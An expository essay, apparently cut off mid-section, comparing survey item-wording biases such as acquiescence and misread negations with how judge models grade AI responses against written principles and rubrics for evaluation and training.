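# Survey Item-Wording Effects as a Guide to Wording AI Principles

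## How does a written AI principle resemble a survey item?

A questionnaire item is a question or statement that a person answers, such as "I enjoy meeting new people". Survey researchers have long known that an item's wording affects the answers. People tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, they misread negations, and they cannot give a clear answer to an item that combines two questions. Much of the craft of writing questionnaires is avoiding these problems.

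Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write principles that resemble survey items. A principle is a short written statement of what an AI response should be or do, and developers use it to judge responses or to train a model. Another language model, called the judge model, usually does the judging. As with a survey item, a person writes a sentence, a respondent or judge model answers with a choice or a number, and someone treats the answer as a measurement. If judge models share some of the weaknesses of survey respondents, a badly worded principle will distort the measurement, and any model trained on that measurement will learn the distortion.

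### From a principle to a training label

The best-known early version comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful outputs. In their earlier work, crowdworkers had picked the better of two responses, and now a language model did this instead. It received a conversation, a principle and two candidate responses, (A) and (B), and had to complete the line "The answer is:". One principle read, "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless."

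The researchers recorded the probability that the judge model gave to each option, rather than just the letter it chose. They scaled the two probabilities to sum to one, so a label could be 80% for A and 20% for B. When the judge first reasoned step by step, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the team restricted them to between 40 and 60 percent because the trained model otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. They combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness to train a preference model, a network that predicts which responses the labellers would favour. They used its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring responses more likely.

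Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for this stage, chosen in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and drew one at random for each comparison. This made the preference model more robust than using a single principle for all the labels. They also rewrote some principles to steer the judge away from preachy or accusatory responses, which seemed to improve the trained model's behavior. This observation was only qualitative, so it is weak evidence that the phrasing affected the model's behavior.

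Many developers have since moved from a few general principles to rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one particular prompt, and a criterion is one separately judged requirement. For a judge model it works as a principle does. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies:

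reward = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

Each c is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each w is a weight. A response that meets two criteria with weights 5 and 2 and fails one with weight 3 earns 0.7. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and give one overall score.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the company's reasons. Claude uses the document to make training data for future versions, including "rankings of possible responses". The announcement does not describe the prompts used to produce those rankings, so it is unclear how far single sentences still act as separate principles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, states that OpenAI trains its models to align to the principles in it. OpenAI has also described rubrics that it uses for evaluation rather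 than training. Models such as GPT-5 helped to write the rubrics, and at least one researcher then reviewed them. The team checked each rubric against sample responses that people had labelled compliant or noncompliant.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a system that writes research reports, gives the most explicit account of rubrics in training. The system's developers trained a judge model on rubric scores and made it the main source of reward. They observed that agreement with human experts often depended more on the quality of the rubric than on the strength of the judge. If that holds elsewhere, improving a rubric's wording may help more than using a stronger judge.

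### What a questionnaire measures

A survey researcher usually wants to measure a trait, a characteristic of a person that nobody can observe directly. An item for measuring politeness, for example, might be "I thank people who help me". The respondent answers on a rating scale, such as from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and the researcher averages the answers to several items into one score.

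Keying is the direction in which an item counts toward a score. "I thank people who help me" is forward-keyed because agreeing raises the politeness score. "I interrupt people" is reverse-keyed because agreeing lowers it. Before averaging, the researcher flips the reverse-keyed answers, so a 5 becomes a 1. Keying is separate from grammar, so "I do not interrupt people" is forward-keyed even though it contains a negation.

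The resulting score should be both reliable and valid. A reliable score is consistent, so a person who scores 4.2 on Monday should score about 4.2 on Friday. A valid score reflects the trait it is meant to measure, so people who score high on politeness should strike those around them as polite. A questionnaire can be reliable without being valid.

### Two ways to draw the comparison

In the most obvious mapping, the principle is the item, the judge model is the respondent, and the quality of the response being judged is the trait being measured. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) already uses some of this survey vocabulary. It starts from "items" and turns them first into statements about the assistant and then into principles that begin "Choose the response that".

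Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, draws the analogy differently, with the response as the examinee, the rubric as the test, and the judge as the scorer. The two versions are compatible, because a person filling in a self-report questionnaire both answers the items and is the thing being measured. Judging splits these roles between the judge and the response, as marking an exam splits them between the scorer and the examinee.

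| Role | Self-report questionnaire | Marked exam | Judging against a principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | Item | Marking criterion | Principle or criterion |
| The one who answers it | Respondent | Marker | Judge model |
| The object of measurement | The same respondent | Candidate | AI response |
| The property | Trait | Knowledge | Quality of the response |

Wording artifacts arise when the reader of an item agrees too readily or overlooks a "not", so each answer reflects both that habit and the property being measured. For the purposes of wording, the judge model is therefore the respondent, even though the developer wants to measure the response it judges.

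Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Microsoft, make the most literal use of the comparison in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Item response theory is a branch of test statistics that models the chance of passing an item. For a response of quality z, the chance of satisfying a criterion is F(a(z − b)), where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The difficulty b is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. The reward is the value of z that best explains all the yes and no verdicts together, given a prior assumption about how quality varies. With a small model and four sets of rubrics, this reward beat the ordinary weighted sum by 1.7 percentage points in the share of criteria satisfied, on a single training run per condition.

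If a rubric's criteria behave like survey items for one trait, the verdicts on all the other criteria should predict the verdict on a missing one. Yazdani and colleagues reported a side result that tests this. Given one response that passed the missing criterion and one that failed it, the prediction ranked the passing response higher 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the criteria have something in common, but they also differ a good deal. What they share may not be quality. GPT-5.5 gave all the verdicts, and a judge that is lenient towards a response would tend to pass it on many criteria, which would also make the verdicts predict one another. Zhu found errors that clustered in this way with a different judge.

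AI criteria can also be keyed like survey items. *EvoRubrics* (2026) assigns positive weights to criteria for desirable features and negative weights to criteria for faults. "The response recommends a dose without asking about allergies" would be a reverse-keyed criterion, since a yes lowers the score. Yazdani and colleagues score avoiding a pitfall as 1, the same reversal that survey researchers apply to reverse-keyed items before averaging.

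### Where the comparison gives out

Survey respondents usually report on themselves, so they know things that no one else can see, and they may want to look good. A judge model rating someone else's text is given the full text and has no obvious counterpart to the wish to look good. The difference is smaller when a model grades its own output, and researchers have documented judge models that prefer their own text.

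A survey also has many respondents, while a labelling run often has one judge. One person's habit of ticking "agree" barely moves the average of a thousand respondents, but a sole judge's habit affects every label. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model with five different judges and got substantially different scores. A plain average over the judges did not beat the best single judge. Results improved only when they gave confident judges more weight and discarded responses on which the judges disagreed strongly. Bai and colleagues had instead used the same judge and varied the sentence it was given.

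The usual reliability statistics are also uninformative when there is only one judge. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-element checklists and computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency, which measures how similarly the elements of a test rank the examinees. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The coefficient barely differed because it mostly reflected how varied the answers were. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative, showing that it accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Zhu tested one judge on a constructed task, but the argument about the statistic does not depend on which judge is used. Giving the same judge the same prompt again measures only random variation in its output, so testing whether wording matters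 requires varying the wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this and treats consistent ratings across versions of a prompt as one part of a judge's reliability.

The last and probably most important difference is that a survey item only measures, while a principle often has to instruct as well. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one list of principles for both. A model receives the principles as instructions for its answer, then rates that answer from 1 to 5 on each of them. Any rating below 3 triggers a critique and a revision, and the original and revised answers can later serve as training data. "Keep answers concise and direct unless a longer response is genuinely necessary" is sensible advice to a writer, but a rater must first decide what counts as necessary. Some sentences in these documents are not items at all.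 OpenAI points out that its Model Spec contains commitments about training intent and deployment, which go beyond directly measurable behaviour.

Because the judgements feed back into training, measuring the model also changes it. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their model began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to hostile prompts. A faulty principle can thus give the model a new habit, whereas a faulty questionnaire gives a wrong estimate without changing the respondent.

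### Which experiments count as evidence

Three kinds of experiment could show whether wording artifacts carry over from people to models, and they deserve different weight.

Self-report studies, which give a language model a questionnaire about itself, are the closest to ordinary surveys in form but the furthest from judging in substance. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about typical chatbot behaviour, such as unsolicited disclaimers, and put each one to 25 models 30 times. The answers were highly consistent. Judge models then rated 2,500 samples of what the models actually wrote, and people rated a subset. The models' self-descriptions were reliable but not valid, since they correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09, while human and judge ratings correlated at 0.51 on average.

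A model's answers about itself can therefore differ greatly in value from its answers about a text. An artifact in the first kind of answer is only a reason to look for the same artifact in the second. The two kinds are not completely separate, however. On one trait, responsiveness, the self-descriptions tracked the judge models' ratings (0.53) better than the human ratings (0.18). Contreras bases this on a single uncorrected test and calls the pattern suggestive.

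Yes/no questions about texts come closer to judging. An experimenter might ask whether a paragraph mentions a deadline, or whether one sentence follows from another. In both tasks the model reads a text and answers a question about it, so a general bias towards "yes" or a failure to register "not" could affect both. But yes/no questions of this kind involve no standard of good and bad, and usually no second response to compare. Finding a wording effect on them makes a similar artifact in judging plausible, especially for rubrics with yes/no criteria, but doesn't show how large it would be.

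Only experiments on judging responses against written criteria bear directly on AI principles, because that is the task the principles are used for. Models do this judging in evaluations as well as in training. In *SpecEval* (2025), for example, judge models scored 16 models against the published specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one Claude model averaged 84% adherence to Anthropic's constitution. Such a score depends on how the judge interprets each statement. The cleanest test keeps the judge and the responses fixed, changes only the wording of the principle, and reports the flip rate, the share of cases in which the judge gives different verdicts for two wordings with the same meaning.

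## Do language models agree too readily, as survey respondents do?

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement, or answer yes to a question, regardless of its content. Nay-saying is the tendency to disagree or answer no regardless of content. Either would matter in a judge model that checks responses against yes/no criteria. An acquiescent judge would mark criteria as satisfied when the response fails them, so training on its verdicts would reward those failures, while a nay-saying judge would withhold reward from responses that deserved it.

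### How strong the tendency is in people

More than a hundred studies have found survey respondents who will agree with almost any assertion, a tendency called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that *Survey Research*, Krosnick's 1999 review of the field, put the size of this effect at around 10%.

The effect is much larger on some topics. Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts asked people yes/no questions about conspiracy theories and misinformation, randomly giving each person one of two opposite versions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, a reply to their work, summarises their finding that acquiescence raised the estimated prevalence of some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%. A 50% increase would make a belief held by 20% of people appear to be held by 30%. The wording made the most difference among younger people, people at either political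 extreme, and people with the least education and numeracy.

One explanation for why survey respondents agree too readily is politeness. They treat a survey somewhat like a conversation, where agreeing is courteous, or they defer to the interviewer as an authority. Another explanation is low effort. Someone asked whether they are an anxious person may search their memory only for anxious moments, find a few and answer yes. Both explanations have plausible counterparts in language models. Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, which can reward agreeableness. A judge model might look for evidence that a response meets a criterion and stop at the first partial match.

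The psychologist Douglas Jackson rewrote every item in a questionnaire on authoritarian attitudes to mean the opposite, then gave both versions to the same people. Those who agreed with the original items tended to agree with the reversed ones too, when they should have disagreed. In 1965 another psychologist, Leonard Rorer, objected that his colleagues had overstated acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Reversed items do leave room for doubt, because a statement and its apparent opposite can both be false. A parent can reject both "Children should always obey" and "Children should never obey" without having any habit of saying no. Research on judge models has the same problem.

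### Separating the answer from the habit

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a simple equation for how a habit of agreeing mixes with a real answer:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale and θ is the respondent's true position on the trait. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias b is positive for someone who tends to agree and negative for someone who tends to disagree.

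Suppose a fairly polite person has θ = 4 on a five-point scale with midpoint m = 3, and leans towards agreeing by b = 0.5. Ignoring random error, their answer to "I thank people who help me" is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5, and their answer to the reverse-keyed "I interrupt people" is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Half the difference between the answers is 1, and adding it to the midpoint gives θ = 4. Half their sum is 3.5, and subtracting the midpoint gives b = 0.5. With only the forward-keyed item, a researcher could not distinguish this person from a more polite one with θ = 4.5 and no bias.

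The equation also gives a test for a whole group, based on the correlation between respondents' average scores on the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. The correlation is negative when people differ mainly in the trait, because those who score high on the forward-keyed items score low on the reverse-keyed ones, and positive when they differ mainly in bias, which moves both averages in the same direction. If the correlation is ρ, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents.

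All of this assumes that the reversed item states the exact opposite of the original. If a respondent can honestly reject both, the equation will count those honest answers as nay-saying.

### Models answering questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 language models (46 openly downloadable and 10 proprietary) and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. The inventory covers five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The forward–reverse correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9–16% of the differences between people and 81–90% of those between models.

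The 81–90% is bias's share of the differences between models, not of each answer. If developers have trained their models towards similar personalities, θ will hardly vary between models, and even a modest b will account for most of the differences. The models did cluster near the middle of the trait scales. Some of the biases were extreme, however. Five models gave the same number for every item, and without them the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

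More capable models were somewhat less biased. Among open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), bias declined only weakly with size, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.25, none statistically significant. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. They matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness but had roughly twice the median person's bias on openness and extraversion.

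The direction of the bias also differed between models, with some agreeing too much and others too little. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that it comes from sycophancy, the habit of pleasing the user, which should push every model the same way. Acquiescence in the ordinary sense doesn't explain the bias either, since it would also be one-sided.

A tendency to agree can make a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks on personality and risk, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average where nearly all the items were forward-keyed, meaning that agreement raised the score. Where the keying was balanced, the correlation dropped to around zero, while people's answers became only a little less consistent. A lenient judge could likewise make a rubric look more reliable than it is if every yes earns reward.

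Earlier work had found only a bias towards agreeing. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item personality test to three models and compared their answers with those of just over a million people. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. Their "agree bias", which equals 2b in the equation above, was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with an average close to zero in people. On the five-point scale, b was therefore 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three models from 2023 are too few to show that language models in general lean towards agreeing, and the larger sample of models suggests that they don't.

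In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested nine models for five biases known from surveys, including acquiescence, the tendency to agree. To test for acquiescence, they reworded 176 opinion-survey questions to invite agreement. For example, a question about whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now", with the options yes and no. Each model answered each version 50 times. No model reproduced the human pattern on all five biases.

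Tjuatja and colleagues also added typos and scrambled letters to the questions. These changes make no difference to people's answers, but they significantly shifted every model's answers. Models trained on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback were less sensitive to the biased wordings and more sensitive to the scrambled letters. If a reworded principle changes a judge's verdicts, a developer therefore needs to know how many verdicts a typo would have changed before attributing the change to the new wording.

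### Yes/no questions about texts

Braun tested a task closer to judging, asking five models about 7,595 legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral version offered two labels, such as "Valid" or "Void". The other versions asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree …?" and "Do you disagree …?". An acquiescent model would choose the first label more often when the wording encouraged that answer.

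In English, the models seemed biased toward "no" rather than toward agreement. When a plain yes/no question replaced the neutral one, they rejected the first label 31% to 203% more often. "No" answers also appeared to increase for four of the five models when the question was "Do you disagree …?", where "no" means agreeing. Braun concluded that the models favored the word "no" itself, whatever it meant. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

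The neutral questions are a poor baseline, though. The first label was correct for 49% of the English texts, and every model chose it more often than that, in one case for 88% of them. Part of the rise in "no" was therefore a correction. The published counts for the English tasks, converted to percentages, allow a comparison with the correct answers instead:

| Model | Chose the first label | Yes to "Is this …?" | Yes to "Do you agree …?" | Yes to "Don't you agree …?" |
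|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% |
| Correct share | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

On the plain question, two models answered yes too often and three too rarely, so they shared no general tendency to say yes. But all five answered yes more often, by 1 to 8 percentage points, when the question asked whether they agreed. Beginning the question with "Don't you agree" raised all five rates by another 4 to 8 points. This second increase is harder to interpret because, as Braun notes, it is not always clear what "yes" means in reply to "Don't you agree".

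The "disagree" questions should have separated the word "no" from the act of disagreeing. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times each model had chosen the second label, and reports that "no" fell in all five models, by 31% to 85%. These figures leave the matter open because answering "no" to a "disagree" question amounts to choosing the first label, not the second.

Pairing the questions removes the need for a baseline. A consistent model would answer yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its yes answers would average 50% over the two. In the paper's main table they average 63%, 60%, 64%, 65% and 49%, in the order of the models above, which suggests a lean towards yes in four of them. But the paper contradicts itself about how answers to the disagree question were counted. According to its description of the scoring, the counts labelled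 "yes" for that question would be "no" answers, and the averages would then be 54%, 32%, 61%, 23% and 43%. The five models do not all lean towards "no" on either reading. Braun has published the raw responses, which could settle which reading is correct.

Here are the four studies side by side:

| Study | Models | Comparison | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | 3 | Forward- and reverse-keyed items about the model itself | Towards agreement |
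| Meyer and colleagues | 56 | The same, with a longer inventory and 24 measures of risk-taking | Both ways, depending on the model |
| Tjuatja and colleagues | 9 | Opinion questions with two options against "wouldn't you agree" versions | No consistent human-like pattern |
| Braun | 5 | A choice of labels against yes/no questions about legal texts | Reported as towards "no" in English, but disputable |

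Some of the conflict comes from the studies' designs. Tjuatja et al. and Braun both changed the answer options along with the wording, so a preference for whichever option came first could look like a preference for or against agreeing. The personality studies kept the same answer scale for both keyings, so they isolate the bias better, but they asked models about themselves. A model's b on "I like to go to parties" may have little relation to its b on "The response states the correct dose".

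### A judge that rejected a criterion and its opposite

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested reversed wordings on an actual judging task. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, judged medical conversations from the HealthBench collection. Clinicians had written criteria for each conversation, and the model marked each criterion as satisfied or violated.

They first trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses, compared with 50% for guessing. This could mean that the judge reacts to how a criterion is worded. It could equally mean that some criteria are hard and most responses fail them, a pattern the classifier could learn from the text even if the judge's verdicts were correct.

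To distinguish these possibilities, the team took 1,000 conversations with responses from two small models, Gemma and Llama, and had another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrite each criterion to mean the reverse. They checked the pairs by hand. Because only the criterion was reversed and the response stayed the same, they expected the verdict to change every time. It changed in 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's.

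In almost all the failures, the judge marked both versions as violated, which on the face of it is extreme nay-saying. It did this in 82.4% of the Gemma pairs and 64.7% of the Llama pairs. It marked both as satisfied, as an acquiescent judge would, in only 0.8% and 3.1%. Across all verdicts, it answered "satisfied" 9% of the time for Gemma and 19% for Llama. If the two versions were strict opposites, consistent verdicts would give 50%.

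But a response can fail both a criterion and its opposite, as with the parent and the obedient children. Suppose the criterion is "advises the patient to call emergency services" and its opposite is "advises the patient not to call emergency services". A response that never mentions emergency services fails both, and a good judge should mark both as violated. Only a strict negation, "does not advise the patient to call emergency services", guarantees that exactly one version is satisfied. Bagaria and colleagues describe the new criteria as reversed in their intended meaning, which could mean either opposites or strict negations. If many of them were opposites, the only clear errors are the pairs in which both versions were marked as satisfied, and there were very few of those.

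Their other experiment supports this explanation. They kept the criterion unchanged and had Mistral-7B write one response to satisfy it and another to violate it. The verdicts changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, but the judge favored neither verdict overall. It marked both responses as satisfactory in 21.7% of pairs and both as violating in 22.7%, and 49% of all its verdicts were "satisfied". Both responses were written with the criterion in mind, so fewer of them would have been silent on it. A general habit of answering "violated" should have shown up in this experiment too.

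In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was a poor judge of these criteria. It recognised 59% of the responses written to satisfy the criterion and 60% of those written to violate it, not far above guessing. Some of the errors may have arisen because Mistral-7B, which wrote the responses, did not always satisfy or violate the criterion as intended. Either way, the low rates of expected change may not be typical of the much stronger models that developers can now use as judges. The rates also overstate the effect of wording, since many of the unchanged verdicts can be explained by responses that did not address the criterion.

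### Judges that pass bad work

Other research has found that judges err toward leniency. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had every model judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting it as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't there.

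Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy could look high despite this problem. A judge that passed everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. It was both stricter than the other judges and better at telling valid feedback from invalid. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

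Jain and colleagues describe how such a judge distorts an average. If g is the true share of valid feedback, v⁺ the chance that the judge passes a valid item and v⁻ the chance that it rejects an invalid one, the share it passes is

P = g·v⁺ + (1 − g)(1 − v⁻)

Suppose 92.5% of the feedback is valid (g = 0.925), and the judge passes 96% of valid feedback (v⁺ = 0.96) but rejects only 25% of invalid feedback (v⁻ = 0.25). It then passes 94.4% of all feedback, about two points too many. If only half the feedback were valid, the same judge would pass 85.5%, which is 35.5 points too many. A lenient judge therefore inflates the pass rate more when less of the feedback is valid.

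Training would suffer more than the averages suggest. If a judge grades one response that satisfies a criterion and one that doesn't, and its errors on the two are independent, it will pass the good one and fail the bad one only 24% of the time (0.96 × 0.25). In 72% of cases it will pass both, so the criterion won't reward the good response more than the bad one.

Combining the judges did not help much. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, since most of the judges had the same bias. Letting any four of the 14 judges veto an item raised this to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. The researchers did better by using human labels to estimate each judge's v⁺ and v⁻ and correcting for them. With labels for five of the feedback-writing models, their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid feedback was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8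 for the veto. This correction is useful for evaluation because it makes a model's overall score more accurate, but it does not identify which individual verdicts were wrong, which is necessary for training.

Thakur and colleagues (2024) found a similar lean in *Judging the Judges*, using a simpler statistical model. They assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with some probability and otherwise marks an answer as correct with probability P₊. An unbiased judge would have a P₊ of 0.5. The estimates were 0.69 for GPT-4, between 0.82 and 0.87 for three smaller models, and 0.99 for Llama2-70B. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a model trained specifically for judging, at 0.19. Zhu's checklist test found a similar lean in Claude Haiku 4.5, which was far more likely to accept an absent element than to reject a present one.

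### Why the directions differ

"Acquiescence" in a judge can mean agreeing with the criterion, whatever it says, or approving of the response, whatever it contains. When a criterion describes a merit, such as "The feedback is correct", both biases lead the judge to answer yes too often. When a criterion describes a fault, such as "The feedback contains a mistake", an agreeable judge would still answer yes too often, but a lenient one would answer no too often.

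Jain and colleagues call their finding an agreeableness bias, but they did not reverse the question, so their results cannot distinguish between the two faults. With only one keying, θ and b in the response equation cannot be estimated separately. The results also cannot distinguish either fault from inability. A judge that fails to spot a bug has no reason to reject feedback that overlooks it, and would accept that feedback however the question was worded.

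A judge's default when it finds nothing may explain much of the difference between these results and those of Bagaria and colleagues. A judge that rejects feedback only when it finds something wrong would seem lenient, because it accepts any feedback whose faults it misses. The same judge would seem harsh when checking whether a response "names the correct dose", because it marks a violation whenever it fails to find the dose. This is a conjecture, and Zhu's result counts against it as a full explanation, because that judge was also looking for required elements and still erred towards accepting them.

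The material differed too. Nearly all of the code feedback was valid, while the medical responses came from small models and often didn't meet the clinicians' requirements. An unsure judge that guesses the more common answer would lean towards passing the code feedback and failing the medical responses. The studies also used different judges, and the questionnaire results suggest that models differ in which way they lean.

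An experiment would separate these explanations by having the same judge assess each human-labelled response against a merit, its strict negation, and the matching fault. An acquiescent judge would answer yes too often to all three, and a nay-saying judge would answer no too often. A lenient judge would answer yes too often to the merit and no too often to the other two. A judge that misses errors would make the same mistakes as a lenient one, but fewer of them on easier material.

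The evidence so far does not show that judge models generally agree too readily with whatever a criterion states. There is better evidence that many of them approve bad work too readily, and rewording a criterion may not fix that. The risk also arises only in formats where the judge can say yes to everything. In the comparisons Bai and colleagues used, the judge had to choose between two responses, so it could favour one because of its position but could not approve both.

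For yes/no criteria, a developer can at least make clear how to grade a response that omits the information. If the dose matters, the criterion should be "Names the correct dose," which a response fails if it gives no dose. That same response would pass "Does not give an incorrect dose."

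## Does a judge read a negated principle correctly?

Adding "not" to a criterion can change which responses satisfy it, as it does with the two criteria about doses. Even when the meaning stays the same, the reader has to keep track of the "not". Survey researchers have studied both problems for decades, but usually under the heading of "reverse-keyed items", which conflates whether an item contains a negation with whether agreeing with it lowers the score.

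### Grammar and scoring direction

Because negation and reverse keying are independent, a principle about politeness can take four forms:

| | Without a negation | With a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed (yes raises the score) | "The response is polite" | "The response is not rude" |
| Reverse-keyed (yes lowers the score) | "The response is rude" | "The response is not polite" |

"The response is rude" is a polar opposite item because it uses an antonym rather than a negation to reverse the meaning. Researchers don't all use the same terms. Kyrychenko and colleagues call "Choose the response that is least aggressive" negatively framed, although it contains no "not".

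A judge can misread a principle or misunderstand how its answer is scored. If it overlooks the "not" in "The response is not rude", it will fail a courteous response. If it misunderstands how "The response is rude" is scored, it may answer "no" for an insulting response to mark it as bad. The scoring program then treats "no" as a finding of no rudeness and applies no penalty.

Several developers use the judge's prompt to try to prevent the scoring error. For criteria with negative points, the prompt in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) instructs the judge to report whether the criterion is met, not whether the response is good. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains at much greater length that the description of a fault may mention what a good answer would contain, and that the judge must not grade on those features. Yazdani and colleagues have the judge answer PRESENT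 when a response commits a "pitfall". Since a pitfall can be an omission, PRESENT sometimes means that the response lacks something. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses the opposite convention, in which a response satisfies a prohibition only if the forbidden thing is absent, so a yes counts in the response's favor.

Instructions this elaborate suggest that judges had been making the error, but not how often. An accident in another study, though it didn't involve negation, gives an idea of how bad such errors can get. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had several judge models score emotional-support conversations on scales from 1 to 10, including one for the severity of contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 222 conversations a score of 8 or more on that scale, and GPT-5.4 scored 218 of those below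 3. The most likely explanation is that the prompt never made clear whether 10 meant many contradictions or none, so the two judges used the scale in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues dropped the scale from their main results, and the ranking of the models hardly changed, so the overall ranking would not have revealed the mistake.

### Why "not rude" need not mean "polite"

Some opposites, which logicians call contradictories, have no middle ground. A person is either alive or dead, so "not dead" means "alive". Other opposites, called contraries, cannot both be true but can both be false. "Small" and "large" are contraries, and so are "polite" and "rude". The reply "The meeting is at 3 p.m." is neither polite nor rude.

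*Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* (Elek and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Kam and colleagues asked people to respond to statements such as "I am tall" and "I am short". People of average height rejected both statements and agreed with both "I am not tall" and "I am not short". Their answers were logical, because "tall" and "short" are contraries and a person can be neither, but a statistical model that treats "short" as the exact reverse of "tall" would count them as inconsistent.

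The wording of an AI principle determines how training treats replies in this middle ground. The reply about the meeting fails "The response is polite" but passes "The response is not rude". Training on the first criterion would reward the model for adding a pleasantry to every such reply, while training on the second would only discourage insults. Swapping one for the other to remove a "not" therefore changes the behavior that the principle rewards.

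Some negated words cover a wider range of meanings than others. Boise State University's *Survey questions or statements written in positive or negative wording*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook, points out that "not excellent" covers good, fair, bad and terrible service, but "not clear" and "unclear" mean nearly the same thing.

Ordinary readers also depart from the strict logic of negation. People told that something is "not big" often infer that it is small, and they make such inferences more readily for one word in a pair of opposites than for the other. So some readers will take "The response is not polite" to mean that the response was rude, and others will take it to mean only that the response lacked warmth. A judge model that learned English from human writing could plausibly read it either way.

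### How people misread reversed items

Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert (2013), in *Reversed Item Bias*, trace the errors to different stages of answering. A respondent understands the item, retrieves relevant memories, forms a judgement, and then chooses an option on the scale. Acquiescence enters only at the last stage, while reversed items cause errors earlier.

Carelessness affects how respondents understand an item. After a few similar statements, a respondent works out what the questionnaire is about and starts answering from their general view of the subject. Someone who has agreed with four statements about feeling good about themselves may agree with a fifth without noticing that it is about feeling bad.

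Because of confirmation bias, people tend to remember whatever fits a question's wording. A question about being anxious, for example, brings anxious moments to mind. A respondent can answer consistently and still score as more talkative if the first item they read is "I tend to be talkative" than if it is "I tend to be quiet."

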